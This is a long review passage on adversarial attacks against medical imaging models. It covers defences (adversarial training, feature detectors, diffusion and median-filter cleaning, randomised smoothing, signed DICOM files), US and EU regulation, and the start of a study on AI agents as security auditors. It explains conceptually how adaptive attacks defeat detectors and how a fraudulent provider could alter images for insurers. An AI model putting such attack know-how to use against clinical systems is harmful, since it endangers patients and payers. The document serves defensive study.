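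A weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a network trained on a mixture of clean and attacked photographs, with a single set of normalisation values, was 49.75% accurate under ten steps of PGD but only 7.03% accurate under AutoAttack. Han and colleagues tested robustness with PGD, so their models may be less robust than they appear. In Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' tests on kidney tiles, PGD and AutoAttack succeeded about equally often against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and transformer. Against the adversarially trained BiT, however, AutoAttack succeeded on 42% of tiles and PGD on only 20% at the highest of the three attack strengths.

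In Han and colleagues' study, adversarial training also improved saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influenced a model's output. Six radiologists rated the maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (points clearly to the disease). For X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for the ordinary model, 2.20 after adversarial training and 2.69 with dual normalisation. Training on random noise gave clearly lower ratings than adversarial training, so the improvement did not come only from seeing more varied images. Even 2.69 is below the level the researchers called a definite partial match, and they did not test whether the maps help doctors make better diagnoses.

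### Few labelled cases and rare diseases

Han and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training needs a lot of data, and many medical collections are small because a specialist has to label each image. When the researchers reduced the X-ray set to 1% and 10% of its size, performance fell for most diseases. Dual normalisation let the models keep improving as the data grew. With a single set of normalisation values, results for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and air around the lung were about the same with 191,027 X-rays as with 19,103.

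Pneumonia was harder for the adversarially trained models, which were less accurate on it than the ordinary model and gave more variable results. It appears in only 2.4% of the X-rays, so the smallest training set would have contained about 46 cases. This is a plausible reason for the poorer results, because a model needs enough examples to find the robust signs of a disease when it can no longer rely on the fragile ones. But if pneumonia was as rare in the 202 test scans, the comparison is based on only about five patients.

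Models trained on small data sets are still vulnerable to attack. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four compact models on 50 images per class from seven MedMNIST sets. On average, the model that did best on unaltered images kept 92% of its performance under common corruptions but only 18% under PGD. The most resistant model kept 30% under PGD, partly because it performed worse on unaltered images. The researchers did not try adversarial training, so the study shows that small models need a defence but not whether adversarial training would work. They also argue that blur, compression and scanner differences cause more failures in practice than deliberate attacks do. If so, a clinic with few images might do better to focus on those problems.

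### Large and three-dimensional images

Han and colleagues expect adversarial training to get harder as the number of dimensions rises. They used single slices of 256 by 256 pixels (65,536 in total). A CT scan of 300 slices, each 512 by 512, has about 79 million pixels, 1,200 times as many, and every step of every attack during training has to process all of them. In the linear example, the attacker's effect also grew with the number of inputs, so the same budget per pixel could do more damage in a full scan. A developer could process a scan in slices or tiles, but would then have to consider an attacker who alters them all.

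How much accuracy a model loses through adversarial training still depends on the task. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) compares human observers, across a range of radiation doses, with a model that judges CT image quality by finding and locating a signal, so that a hospital can choose scanner settings. Adversarial training made the model more robust with no statistically significant loss in performance, which stayed close to that of the human observers. This task is narrower than diagnosing a patient, and a model that has to find the same things as a human observer may depend less on patterns people cannot see.

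### Differences between patients and hospitals

An average loss in accuracy can hide a large loss for a small group of patients. If accuracy falls by 5 points for 900 patients and by 25 points for another 100, the average loss is 7 points. The pneumonia results give some reason to worry about groups with few training examples, but they concern a rare disease, not a small group of patients. The main results from Mouton, Han, Ghaffari Laleh and their colleagues are averages over all patients, so they don't show whether some groups lose more accuracy than others.

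Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation*, did divide patients by age and sex, but to study how well models trained on one group work on another. They trained simple logistic regression models on MIMIC-III intensive-care records from one group, such as men or people under 60, and tested them on a different group. Adding adversarial examples to the training data improved predictions of death in hospital in almost every combination. However, the researchers tried several weights for the adversarial examples and reported only the best result for each combination, which overstates the benefit. They also let 714 summary values change by the same amount, with no rules to keep the record plausible. They did not attack the finished models, so the study does not test adversarial training as a defence.

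Models are commonly moved to another hospital, and in two imaging studies adversarial training did not clearly improve their performance on patients there. These results are less encouraging than Mouton and colleagues' tests on corrupted images. Han and colleagues trained on X-rays from one American institution and tested on another's. Their best adversarially trained model performed about as well as the ordinary one, and slightly worse for some diseases. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested on slides from new hospitals in Germany and Switzerland. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet's AUROC slightly on unaltered kidney slides and by 0.028 on stomach slides.

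The difference may lie in what changes between hospitals. Blur and noise destroy fine patterns, so a model that has learned not to rely on those patterns copes better. A new hospital may also have sicker patients, different staining chemicals or different labelling habits, and relying less on fine patterns doesn't help with those. To find out whether adversarial training is worth its drawbacks for this purpose, researchers would have to compare it with ordinary training on blurred, noisy and recoloured images, testing both on scans from several hospitals that supplied no training data.

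## Checking inputs before the model reads them

Adversarial training changes the diagnostic model, often making it less accurate, and a hospital can rarely retrain a product it has bought. Several defences work on the input instead. Software can check the image for signs of an attack, clean it, or run the model on many noisy copies and use the most common result. The hospital can also digitally sign each image file when the scanner creates it, so that later changes can be detected.

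### How a detector recognises an attacked image

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones. The model bases its answer on the numbers in the last few layers, called deep features. Many detectors check whether these features resemble those of genuine images.

A kernel density detector compares an image with training images of the class that the model has just predicted. Its score is

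$$\mathrm{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *Xₖ* is the set of training images in class *k*, *z* gives an image's features and σ sets how quickly the comparison fades with distance. A training image with identical features adds 1 to the sum, one at a distance of σ adds 0.37, and one at three times that distance adds almost nothing. Suppose an attack makes the model call a diseased retina healthy. The features have crossed the boundary between the two classes, but they may still lie far from those of ordinary healthy retinas. The score is then low, and the detector raises an alarm.

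A deep-feature detector learns from examples to distinguish genuine images from attacked ones. Ma and colleagues trained a random forest, a large group of decision trees that vote, on the features of both kinds of image.

They tested both detectors on the retinal, chest and skin models that their attacks had defeated. Whatever the attack, the kernel density detector told attacked images from genuine ones with an AUROC above 0.99, and the deep-feature detector with an AUROC above 0.98. Two other detectors did worse in most tests, and one scored only 0.65 on skin images attacked with FGSM. Deep-feature detectors trained only on FGSM examples, or only on PGD examples, also recognised the other three attacks perfectly. On everyday photographs, similar detectors often score below 0.80 against some attacks.

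To explain why attacks on medical images were easy to detect, Ma and colleagues mapped the image areas that most influenced each answer. In a photograph of a cat, an attack shifted the most influential area from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat, whereas in medical images it shifted from the lesion to tissue unrelated to the diagnosis. Genuine medical images also produced simple patterns in the network's later layers, so a small distortion stood out. The maps are selected illustrations, so this explanation is much less well supported than the detection results.

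They also warned that their result might not last. The attacks they tested came from research on everyday photographs and were not designed to avoid detection. A future attack might exploit the diseased area itself and produce features that look normal, which could deceive both the model and the detector.

### Attacks designed with the detector in mind

An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a change that reverses the diagnosis while keeping the detector's score normal. *Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021) tested four existing detectors against such attacks on retinal photographs. The kernel density detector's AUROC fell to between 0.46 and 0.58, about as good as guessing. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 10% of genuine photographs, it caught at most 1.4% of the attacked ones. Another detector's AUROC was at most 0.05, meaning it almost always rated attacked photographs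 as more normal than genuine ones. The most resistant of the four had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.83.

The attacker could change each pixel by up to about 16 brightness steps, which is a large limit, and a smaller one would make it harder to satisfy both conditions. But the results show that a defence's high score against standard attacks does not predict how well it will work against an attacker who adapts to it.

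Yao and colleagues proposed a detector trained on attacks against itself. It checks early layers of the network as well as late ones, because attacks have less freedom to alter the early layers and so leave traces there. Its AUROC stayed above 0.90 even when the attacker knew all its parameters, and compressing the image first raised this to almost 1. But against one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack on retinal photographs, compression lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.92. The same researchers designed the defence and chose the attacks on it, and they used the same maximum budget in training and testing.

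### A detector that adds noise

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a simpler method for radiology and retinal images. Software adds weak random noise to the image and runs the model again. A genuine image should get nearly the same score as before, whereas noise tends to disrupt a computed perturbation and push the score back towards the original class. The software repeats this eight times, takes the median change, and raises an alarm if it exceeds

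$$\theta = 2 \cdot \mathrm{std}(t)$$

where *t* stands for the changes that noise causes in genuine images. The method needs no second model and no retraining.

Across three networks, three image collections and four attacks, the method detected 94.8% of attacked images on average and raised a false alarm on 3.0% of genuine ones. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM attacks on retinal photographs. The researchers first discarded images that the model had misclassified and attacks that had failed. They also chose the noise strength that worked best in these same tests, so the method would probably perform somewhat worse in a clinic.

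Results were worse for borderline images, which a fraudster has most reason to choose. For one chest X-ray model, the detector caught 98% of attacks and flagged 1.8% of genuine images when the model's score was within 0.2 of the correct label. For the 128 images that the model classified correctly but less confidently, the paper's counts imply that the detector caught roughly 80% of attacks and flagged roughly 7% of genuine images. Some of the attacks it missed may have failed anyway.

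Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did not test the method against adaptive attacks. They argue instead that attacks that survive noise are hard to create, and in their conclusion they claim "the inability to craft an adaptive attack". Their tests do not support this claim, because each iterative attack stopped as soon as the model's answer changed. This leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can easily push it back. An attacker who expected the noise would continue past that point and look for a change that works on many noisy copies.

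The researchers acknowledge that the method is weaker against patches, because slight noise barely affects them. They add that a radiologist would easily see a patch, but this helps only if a radiologist looks at the image.

### Why most alarms would be false

Like a radiologist looking for fake mammograms, even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If *p* is the share of images that are attacked, *s* the share of attacked images that the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine images that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

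$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of genuine images, and one image in 10,000 is attacked. In a million images, 100 are attacked. The detector catches 95 of these but also flags 49,995 genuine images, so only about 0.2% of its alarms, or one in 527, are real. With the average figures for the noise-based detector, the share would be 0.3%.

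Catching the last 5% of attacks would hardly change this, because the false alarms come from the genuine images. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one genuine image in 10,500. To show such a low rate with 95% confidence, a developer would have to run the detector on more than 30,000 genuine images without a false alarm, whereas the chest X-ray test set for the noise-based detector had 624 images.

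A larger share of a detector's alarms are real where attacks are common. In the earlier example of an insurer with 80 attacked images among 400 expensive, borderline claims, the same detector would catch 76 and wrongly flag 16 others, so 83% of its alarms would be real. A payer therefore has more use for a detector than a hospital that reads its own scans does, provided that the detector works on borderline images and withstands adaptive attacks.

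### What a clinic can do with an alarm

A department that processes 500 images a day would have about 25 false alarms daily and one attacked image every 20 days. If each alarm took five minutes to resolve, staff would spend about two hours a day on them. They might soon start dismissing alarms without looking, and so miss the rare real one.

The simplest response is for a radiologist to read the flagged image without seeing the model's answer. This works against invisible noise, because the image still shows the patient's true condition, but not against alterations such as those in CT-GAN, which also deceived radiologists. Where software screens patients without a doctor, staff could instead take a new image under supervision, making any edit to the old file irrelevant. This is easy with a retinal camera but harder to justify with a CT scan, which exposes the patient to radiation again.

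False alarms may also affect some patients more than others. A kernel density detector flags images that differ from its training images, which can include those showing a rare disease or taken on a new scanner. These patients would wait longer for a result, but an extra reading might help them because the model is probably less reliable on their images too.

A payer can learn more from the number of alarms a doctor's images trigger than from any single alarm. If a doctor submits 200 genuine images, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate flags about ten, and chance alone would rarely take the number above 20. A doctor with 40 alarms therefore deserves a closer look, though the payer would first have to rule out innocent causes, such as an old camera that affects every image from that practice.

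### Cleaning the image with an autoencoder

With cleaning, nobody has to decide how to handle an alarm, because the software filters every image and the model always gives an answer. The filter can be an autoencoder, a network that converts an image into an internal code and rebuilds the image from that code. Developers train it on genuine images to make the copy match the original as closely as possible. They hope the code will keep anatomy and drop adversarial noise.

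Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024) tested an autoencoder defence on chest X-rays of children aged one to five in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*. Three models classified the images as healthy, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. The paper reports accuracies of 83% to 86% on unaltered images and 28% to 38% under attack. Guessing would give about 33%. The autoencoder raised accuracy under attack by at most 16 points, never above 49%, and lowered it by four points in one test.

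Even this modest benefit is doubtful. For one model, the paper gives an accuracy of 84% on unaltered images in one table and a recall of 38% in another. The paper weights recall by class size, which makes it equal to accuracy, so the two figures cannot both be right. The attacks also did about as much damage with a budget of 0.001 as with one 400 times as large, possibly because the models were already close to guessing on these images.

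The design may also be at fault. In the paper's listed configuration, the code contains 100,352 numbers, twice as many as the image has pixels, so the network is not forced to discard anything. Yet the reported error corresponds to a typical difference of about 34 brightness steps per pixel between the image and its copy, far larger than the changes made by many of the attacks that cleaning is meant to remove.

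### Cleaning with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. To clean an image *x*, the software first adds noise deliberately:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;n$$

Here *n* is random noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image is kept. The diffusion model then removes the noise from *xₜ* to produce a plausible image, which the diagnostic model reads. The added noise masks the attacker's pattern, so the denoising step is unlikely to restore it.

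*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced the method as DiffPure, found that the added noise must be strong enough to remove the attack but weak enough to preserve what determines the image's class. *NADD* (2026) likewise explains that too much noise removes the image's overall content, which makes the classifier misread the cleaned version more often. This limit on noise restricts how strong an attack the method can withstand.

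Small lesions make it harder to choose how much noise to add. If α is 0.96 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 25 brightness steps. Suppose a lesion is five steps brighter than the surrounding tissue. If it covers 400 pixels, the noise averages out to about 1.3 steps over its area and the lesion is still recoverable. If it covers four pixels, the average noise is nearly 13 steps, which hides the lesion. The diffusion model then fills the area with whatever was usual in its training images, which is probably healthy tissue.

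*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applied the method to tissue samples with metastatic cancer. It argues that reliable attacks on diffusion models are harder to design because the cleaning is random. The randomness may mean more work for an attacker, but here too the attacker can average over many random runs.

### The danger of erasing small lesions

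Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *MedRDF*, object to cleaning methods such as random resizing and compression, which were borrowed from research on everyday photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much the same information, so these methods can discard some and keep the subject recognisable. But a lesion in a medical image may occupy only a few pixels, and the same methods can remove it.

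A median filter can entirely remove a small spot, however bright. A 3 by 3 filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine pixels in the square centred on it. A bright spot of 2 by 2 pixels fills at most four of those nine places, so the middle value always comes from the background.

There is little evidence on how often cleaning hides real disease. Yao and colleagues say that their compression step had a minimal effect on classification, but an average over whole images could conceal a loss confined to the smallest lesions. Xu and colleagues tested their method on skin photographs reduced from 600 by 450 pixels to 28 by 28. Each remaining pixel covers about 21 by 16 original pixels, so the reduction removed the finest detail before any defence was applied.

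A useful test would compare how many lesions of known size the model finds in unaltered scans before and after cleaning, counting small and large lesions separately. Hospitals need this comparison more than the average accuracy under attack, because cleaning affects every patient.

### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

The defences so far come with measurements but no proof. Randomised smoothing offers a proof, also without changing the model's weights. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and reports the most common answer:

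$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \; P\big(h(x+\eta)=k\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here *h* is the original model, η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and *g* is the new, smoothed model.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. If an attacker moves the image a short distance, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so most copies still get the same answer. Suppose a share *p* of the copies agree on "healthy". After a change of total size *d*, the share that still say "healthy" is at least

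$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. "Healthy" keeps its majority as long as this stays above one half, which gives the certified radius:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

If the noise is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and 99% of copies agree, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and *R* is 0.58. Whatever method an attacker uses, a change with a total size below 0.58 cannot alter the answer. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so 0.58 is equivalent to changing one value by 148 brightness steps or 100 values by about 15 steps each.

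Most of the attacks in earlier sections change every value slightly. A total change of 0.58, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, allows only 0.58/√150,528 per value, or about 0.0015, which is 0.4 of a brightness step (1/255). The guarantee therefore does not cover a change of one step in every value, even though the defence added noise of about 64 steps. Covering that change at the same level of agreement would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.65 (about 166 steps), which would obscure most scans.

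In practice, the software has to estimate the true level of agreement from a sample. If 990 of 1,000 copies agree, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that the true share is at least about 97.6%, which lowers the certified radius to 0.49. The certificate also does not show whether the answer is correct, so if the model misses a cancer in nearly every copy, the software certifies the wrong diagnosis.

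Most diagnostic models perform poorly on images with such heavy noise unless developers have trained them on it. A hospital that doesn't want to retrain its model can denoise the images first, but this again risks erasing small lesions.

### MedRDF's majority vote

MedRDF applies smoothing to medical models already in use. It makes many copies of each image and adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. It then cleans each copy with a median filter, runs the existing model on it, and takes the most common diagnosis. If a statistical test shows that the two leading diagnoses are too close, MedRDF abstains. With 1,000 copies, a split of 520 to 480 could easily arise by chance, but one of 560 to 440 could not. MedRDF also reports a confidence score, so that doctors can accept high-scoring diagnoses and re-examine low-scoring ones.

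Xu and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays showing COVID-19, viral pneumonia or healthy lungs. The table gives its accuracy with a ResNet-50 at five noise levels.

| Images | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.15 | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.4% | 91.6% | 77.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 91.1% | 91.2% | 84.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 87.8% | 91.4% | 89.4% | 73.0% | 46.6% |

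At a noise level of 0.1, the attack appears to do almost no harm. More noise quickly ruins the diagnosis of unaltered images, and at 0.3 it is no better than guessing.

In the same table, at a noise level of 0.15, MedRDF was 77.4% accurate on unaltered X-rays and 89.4% accurate on attacked ones. An effective attack cannot make the system more accurate, so these attacks did not work against MedRDF. Xu and colleagues computed them against the ResNet-50 alone, without the noise, the filter or the vote, so the results cover only an attacker who doesn't know that MedRDF is there. The certified radius above does not establish how well MedRDF would resist an attacker who does know, because its proof assumes Gaussian noise.

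The computing time is acceptable for most clinical work. With a smaller network, 1,000 copies took 1.1 seconds per X-ray. Using 100,000 copies took 88 seconds and hardly improved accuracy. Abstentions and low confidence scores are a bigger burden in practice, since each is in effect an alarm that a doctor has to resolve.

### Sealing the image at capture

Detection and cleaning both try to infer tampering from the picture, while a cryptographic hash checks the file directly. Finlayson and colleagues wanted hospitals to store this digital fingerprint when an image is captured. The hash is a short code, often 64 characters, computed from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one pixel by one brightness step gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. An investigator compares the stored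 hash with the hash of the file that reached the model, and the check works even if the attacker knows about it.

A hash does not protect an image if an intruder can replace both. One solution is to keep the hashes in a separate, secure store. Another is a digital signature, which the scanner creates by signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but an intruder who alters the image cannot sign the new hash without the secret key.

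Finlayson and colleagues wanted to extend the American rules for clinical laboratories to cover tampering. They considered health care well suited to such a change because it is already strictly regulated, with an emphasis on accountability and standard procedures. The comparison with laboratories is weaker for photographs taken in a private practice, because the dermatologist who operates the camera may also be the person who gets paid, whereas an outside laboratory usually gains nothing from a particular blood result.

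### Support in the DICOM standard and the state of hospital networks

Hospitals store and send scans in the DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) format, which already supports digital signatures, although the CT-GAN researchers had never seen a hospital archive use them. A signature can cover selected parts of a file, such as the pixels but not the patient's name, and one file can carry several signatures.

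Bortsova and colleagues point out that DICOM and the software around it date from before cybersecurity was a concern, which has left serious gaps. Investigators found 45 million medical images on unprotected servers in countries including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. The images came with patients' details, and anyone could open them without hacking tools. That count is from 2020 and may be out of date. The finding shows that outsiders could read the files but does not prove that they could change them.

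Preventing people from reading medical images and preventing them from changing those images require different protections. Encryption and passwords keep outsiders from reading images, and encryption also makes images hard to alter in transit. Neither stops an authorised employee from editing a file before sending it to an insurer. A digital signature made by the scanner would expose that edit but would not keep the scan private.

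### What a seal cannot prove

Hospital staff crop images, adjust the contrast, compress them for storage and remove names before research, and a diagnostic model usually needs a smaller version than the scanner produces. Each of these legitimate changes alters the file's hash. If 1% of genuine files failed the hash check for such reasons and one file in 10,000 was altered maliciously, only about 1% of failures would be due to tampering. That share is five times higher than for the detector in the earlier example, but a failed check would still be a poor basis for accusing anyone.

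Hospitals can avoid many of these failures by checking the file earlier. The scanner signs the original image, and the payer or hospital verifies the signature before trusted software crops and shrinks the image for the model. If another program has to process the image before this check, it can add its own signature so that an investigator can trace each step. A hash that tolerates small differences would be more convenient, but it would also tolerate adversarial noise.

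The rules for unsigned files matter just as much. Old scanners cannot sign images, and if a payer accepts unsigned images without question, a fraudster only has to remove the signature and claim the image came from an old scanner. A payer could phase in a signature requirement, starting with new equipment and expensive claims, and send unsigned images to a human reviewer in the meantime.

A signature proves only that the file has not changed since capture, so it cannot reveal a patch on the lens or a camera angle chosen to mislead the model. The camera will also sign a photograph of an altered print, which may still fool the model, as in the printing test by Kurakin and colleagues. A doctor could also take 40 genuine pictures and submit the most persuasive one with a valid signature. If the camera numbered its exposures and signed the numbers, the payer could at least see that there were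 39 others and ask for them.

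## What regulators ask for and what they could require

The main binding American law on the cybersecurity of medical devices, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, does not mention adversarial examples. A draft from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does, but developers do not have to follow it. The European Union's AI Act also mentions them and will bind developers, but its requirements for medical devices have not yet taken effect. None of these texts specifies how strong an attack a model must withstand.

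### Binding law and advice in the United States

Congress added section 524B in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), it mainly requires developers to maintain processes that "provide a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure" and to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after the device goes on sale. The law covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features open to cyber threats. It would not cover a retinal camera with built-in AI and no way of connecting, although an adversarial patch on the lens would work as well on that camera as on a connected one.

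It is unclear what "reasonable assurance" means for adversarial examples. A developer can usually fix a flaw in network software with a patch, but nobody knows how to build an accurate deep learning model that withstands every small change to its input. No developer could comply with a rule that counted every adversarial example as a weakness to fix, but a rule that counted none would fail to cover a known way of causing errors in the device.

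The FDA fills such gaps with guidance. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued as final guidance in February 2026, recommends how to design and label devices and what to include in an application, and it covers section 524B. Guidance is advice, so a developer may satisfy the law in another way. But the developer must then persuade the agency that the alternative is good enough, so many will probably follow the guidance.

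| Text | Status in late 2026 | Relevance to altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding | General duty to keep devices secure |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Final, advisory | How to meet that duty |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Draft, advisory | Names model evasion and suggests tests and controls |
| FDA guidance on change control plans, August 2025 | Final, advisory | How to agree model updates in advance |
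| FDA discussion paper on generative AI, August 2026 | Request for comments | Sorts devices by autonomy and by the harm an error could do |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but high-risk duties not yet in force | Names adversarial examples and requires measures against them |

The January 2025 draft was still not final in October 2026, 21 months after publication. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that October that it had moved to the top list for fiscal 2027. Developers designing products now cannot be sure what the final version will contain.

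### The tests in the FDA's draft

The FDA's 2025 draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* lists model evasion among seven AI risks that cyber threats can affect. It suggests two controls, adversarial training and strict checks that input data fit expected patterns. It also warns that adversarial training can make a model less accurate, and asks developers to explain how they managed the trade-off. That request is useful because developers have to measure the loss of accuracy before they can explain it. But the draft does not specify how much accuracy they may give up.

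The draft recommends at least two security tests, and a model could pass both without being tested on an adversarial example. Fuzz testing means sending the software malformed data, such as a truncated file or a letter where a number belongs, to see whether it crashes. But an X-ray altered by PGD is a valid file with valid pixel values, so the software processes it normally and gives the wrong answer. Penetration testing can expose unencrypted hospital traffic, as it did for the CT-GAN researchers, but it does not cover a dermatologist who uploads her own altered photographs.

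Input checks have the same limit. They can reject an age that contradicts the date of birth, or a blood acidity that doesn't fit the other results, but a pixel that is one brightness step too bright would pass any simple check.

The FDA's reviewers could still ask for more, since the draft tells developers to explain why their testing suits the model's risks. The final version could make this clearer with small changes:

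- Add an attack computed against the model to the minimum tests.
- Recommend cryptographic hashes for patient data. The draft suggests them against poisoned training data but does not list them among its controls for evasion.
- State whether the "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data" that developers should test include deliberate ones, such as rotating a skin photograph.

The draft also recommends that developers report performance by age, sex, race, hospital and type of equipment. If a developer reported these figures before and after adversarial training, reviewers could see whether small groups of patients lost more accuracy than others, which research has left open.

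### Europe and the United Kingdom

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. It names adversarial examples and model evasion, and requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to and control such attacks. The article is more explicit than section 524B, but the words "where appropriate" leave developers and assessors to decide which products need protection and how much.

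Most AI that helps diagnose patients would count as high-risk, because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess it. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, delayed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including medical devices.

Article 15 may never apply to medical devices directly. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements do not apply automatically. The Commission could then write similar requirements into device law. Manufacturers would have one set of rules to follow, but patients' protection against adversarial examples would depend on whether the new text kept Article 15's reference to them.

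The United Kingdom is also rewriting its device rules. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, reports that a government plan of July 2026 promised a reformed framework and a law on "international reliance", under which the UK would use other countries' approvals. Reliance saves developers from repeating the same tests, but if the first regulator never tested a model under attack, the second may not either. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes an October 2026 conference where American and British regulators discussed frameworks for generative AI. In 2021 the two countries' regulators and Canada's published ten principles for machine learning in devices, which call for good security practices but do not specify a test.

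### Payers' software and other gaps

The FDA has authority over software only if it meets the legal definition of a device. In 2016 Congress excluded from that definition software for the administrative support of a health care facility, for electronic patient records and for some kinds of decision support, according to the Congressional Research Service. Software that reads images is generally still regulated. A tool that analyses the image itself cannot use the exemption for decision support, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026).

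Under American law, an insurer's approval software is generally not a medical device, because its purpose is to decide whether to pay, not to diagnose or treat anyone. The same melanoma classifier could be regulated as a device when a dermatologist uses it to choose a treatment but not when an insurer uses it to check the bill. The law therefore covers the radiologist's software, where usually nobody gains from a wrong answer, but not the insurer's software, where the person sending the data often gains from one.

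A reasonable argument for keeping that line is that the FDA's expertise is in whether products are safe and effective for patients, and a fraudulent payment is a different kind of harm. In its letter *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks the agency to leave out tools that do not meet the statutory definition. If the FDA does so, another body will have to deal with the risk to payers.

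Current payer rules mostly protect patients from wrongful refusals. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans within Medicare, require a suitably qualified clinician to review a refusal based on medical necessity. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 2025, stops software from making such refusals by itself and lets state regulators inspect it. A manipulated request that is approved never reaches a clinician for this review. Fraud law applies to the provider only once somebody has noticed the change and can show it was deliberate.

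European law covers more of the software that payers use. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that sets health insurance prices and software that public authorities use to decide eligibility for health care services. Article 15 will therefore apply to some payers, though the list does not name private insurers' claims software.

In the United States, CMS could require an attack test without a new law by writing it into its contracts with the six companies that review treatment requests for its WISeR trial. Private insurers could do the same with their suppliers. They have a financial reason to, since they lose money when a false claim succeeds, but that reason is weaker if they can recover their losses through higher premiums.

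Regulation also has a gap for models that hospitals build themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA head Scott Gottlieb has called on Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than treat them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. A hospital that builds and uses its own model controls most of the data, so evasion is probably a smaller risk than ordinary error, unless the model's output affects what the hospital can bill.

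### What a meaningful test would report

A rule that merely required "adversarial testing" would achieve little, because a developer can choose an attack that is bound to fail. The results need enough detail for a reviewer to see what the model withstood:

| Part of the test | Too vague to use | More useful |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outside hacker | A doctor who submits photographs, can send 1,000 queries and has trained a surrogate |
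| Allowed changes | ε = 0.1 for every field | A list of fixed fields, permitted code substitutions and consistency rules |
| Attack | FGSM on the bare model | A long attack on the whole product, by someone who knows its filters and detectors |
| Result | Average accuracy under attack | How often the attacker got the answer he wanted on inputs the model first got right, with borderline cases reported separately |
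| Clinical cost | Accuracy "maintained" | Missed cases and false alarms per 1,000 patients, before and after hardening |

The last row needs the most patients. If a model finds 90% of cancers in a test with 200 cancer patients, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. A loss of two points, or 20 more missed cancers per 1,000 cancer patients, could easily go unnoticed. To narrow the margin to two points, the developer would need about 860 cancer patients. Testing the original and hardened models on the same patients would reduce that number, because the comparison then depends only on the patients for whom the two models disagree.

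In its draft, the FDA already recommends hiding test data from the people who build a model so that they cannot tune the model to the test. An attack test should likewise hide from the developer which attacks the evaluator will use, though the evaluator needs full knowledge of the defence.

### AI agents as security auditors

Few hospitals employ anyone who could run such a test. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) examined whether AI agents could do it. The agents were language models that could run commands on a computer. Each received a finished clinical model, patient data and a written outline of four tests, but no working code. It could use up to 40 commands to write and run the programs and file a report.

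The first test was an FGSM attack that used a surrogate to estimate the gradient. The second checked whether an outsider could tell that a particular patient's record was in the training data. The third measured calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens to patients. The fourth counted how many small steps towards a patient with the opposite outcome it took to change the prediction. The agent converted each result to a score between 0 and 1 and combined them:

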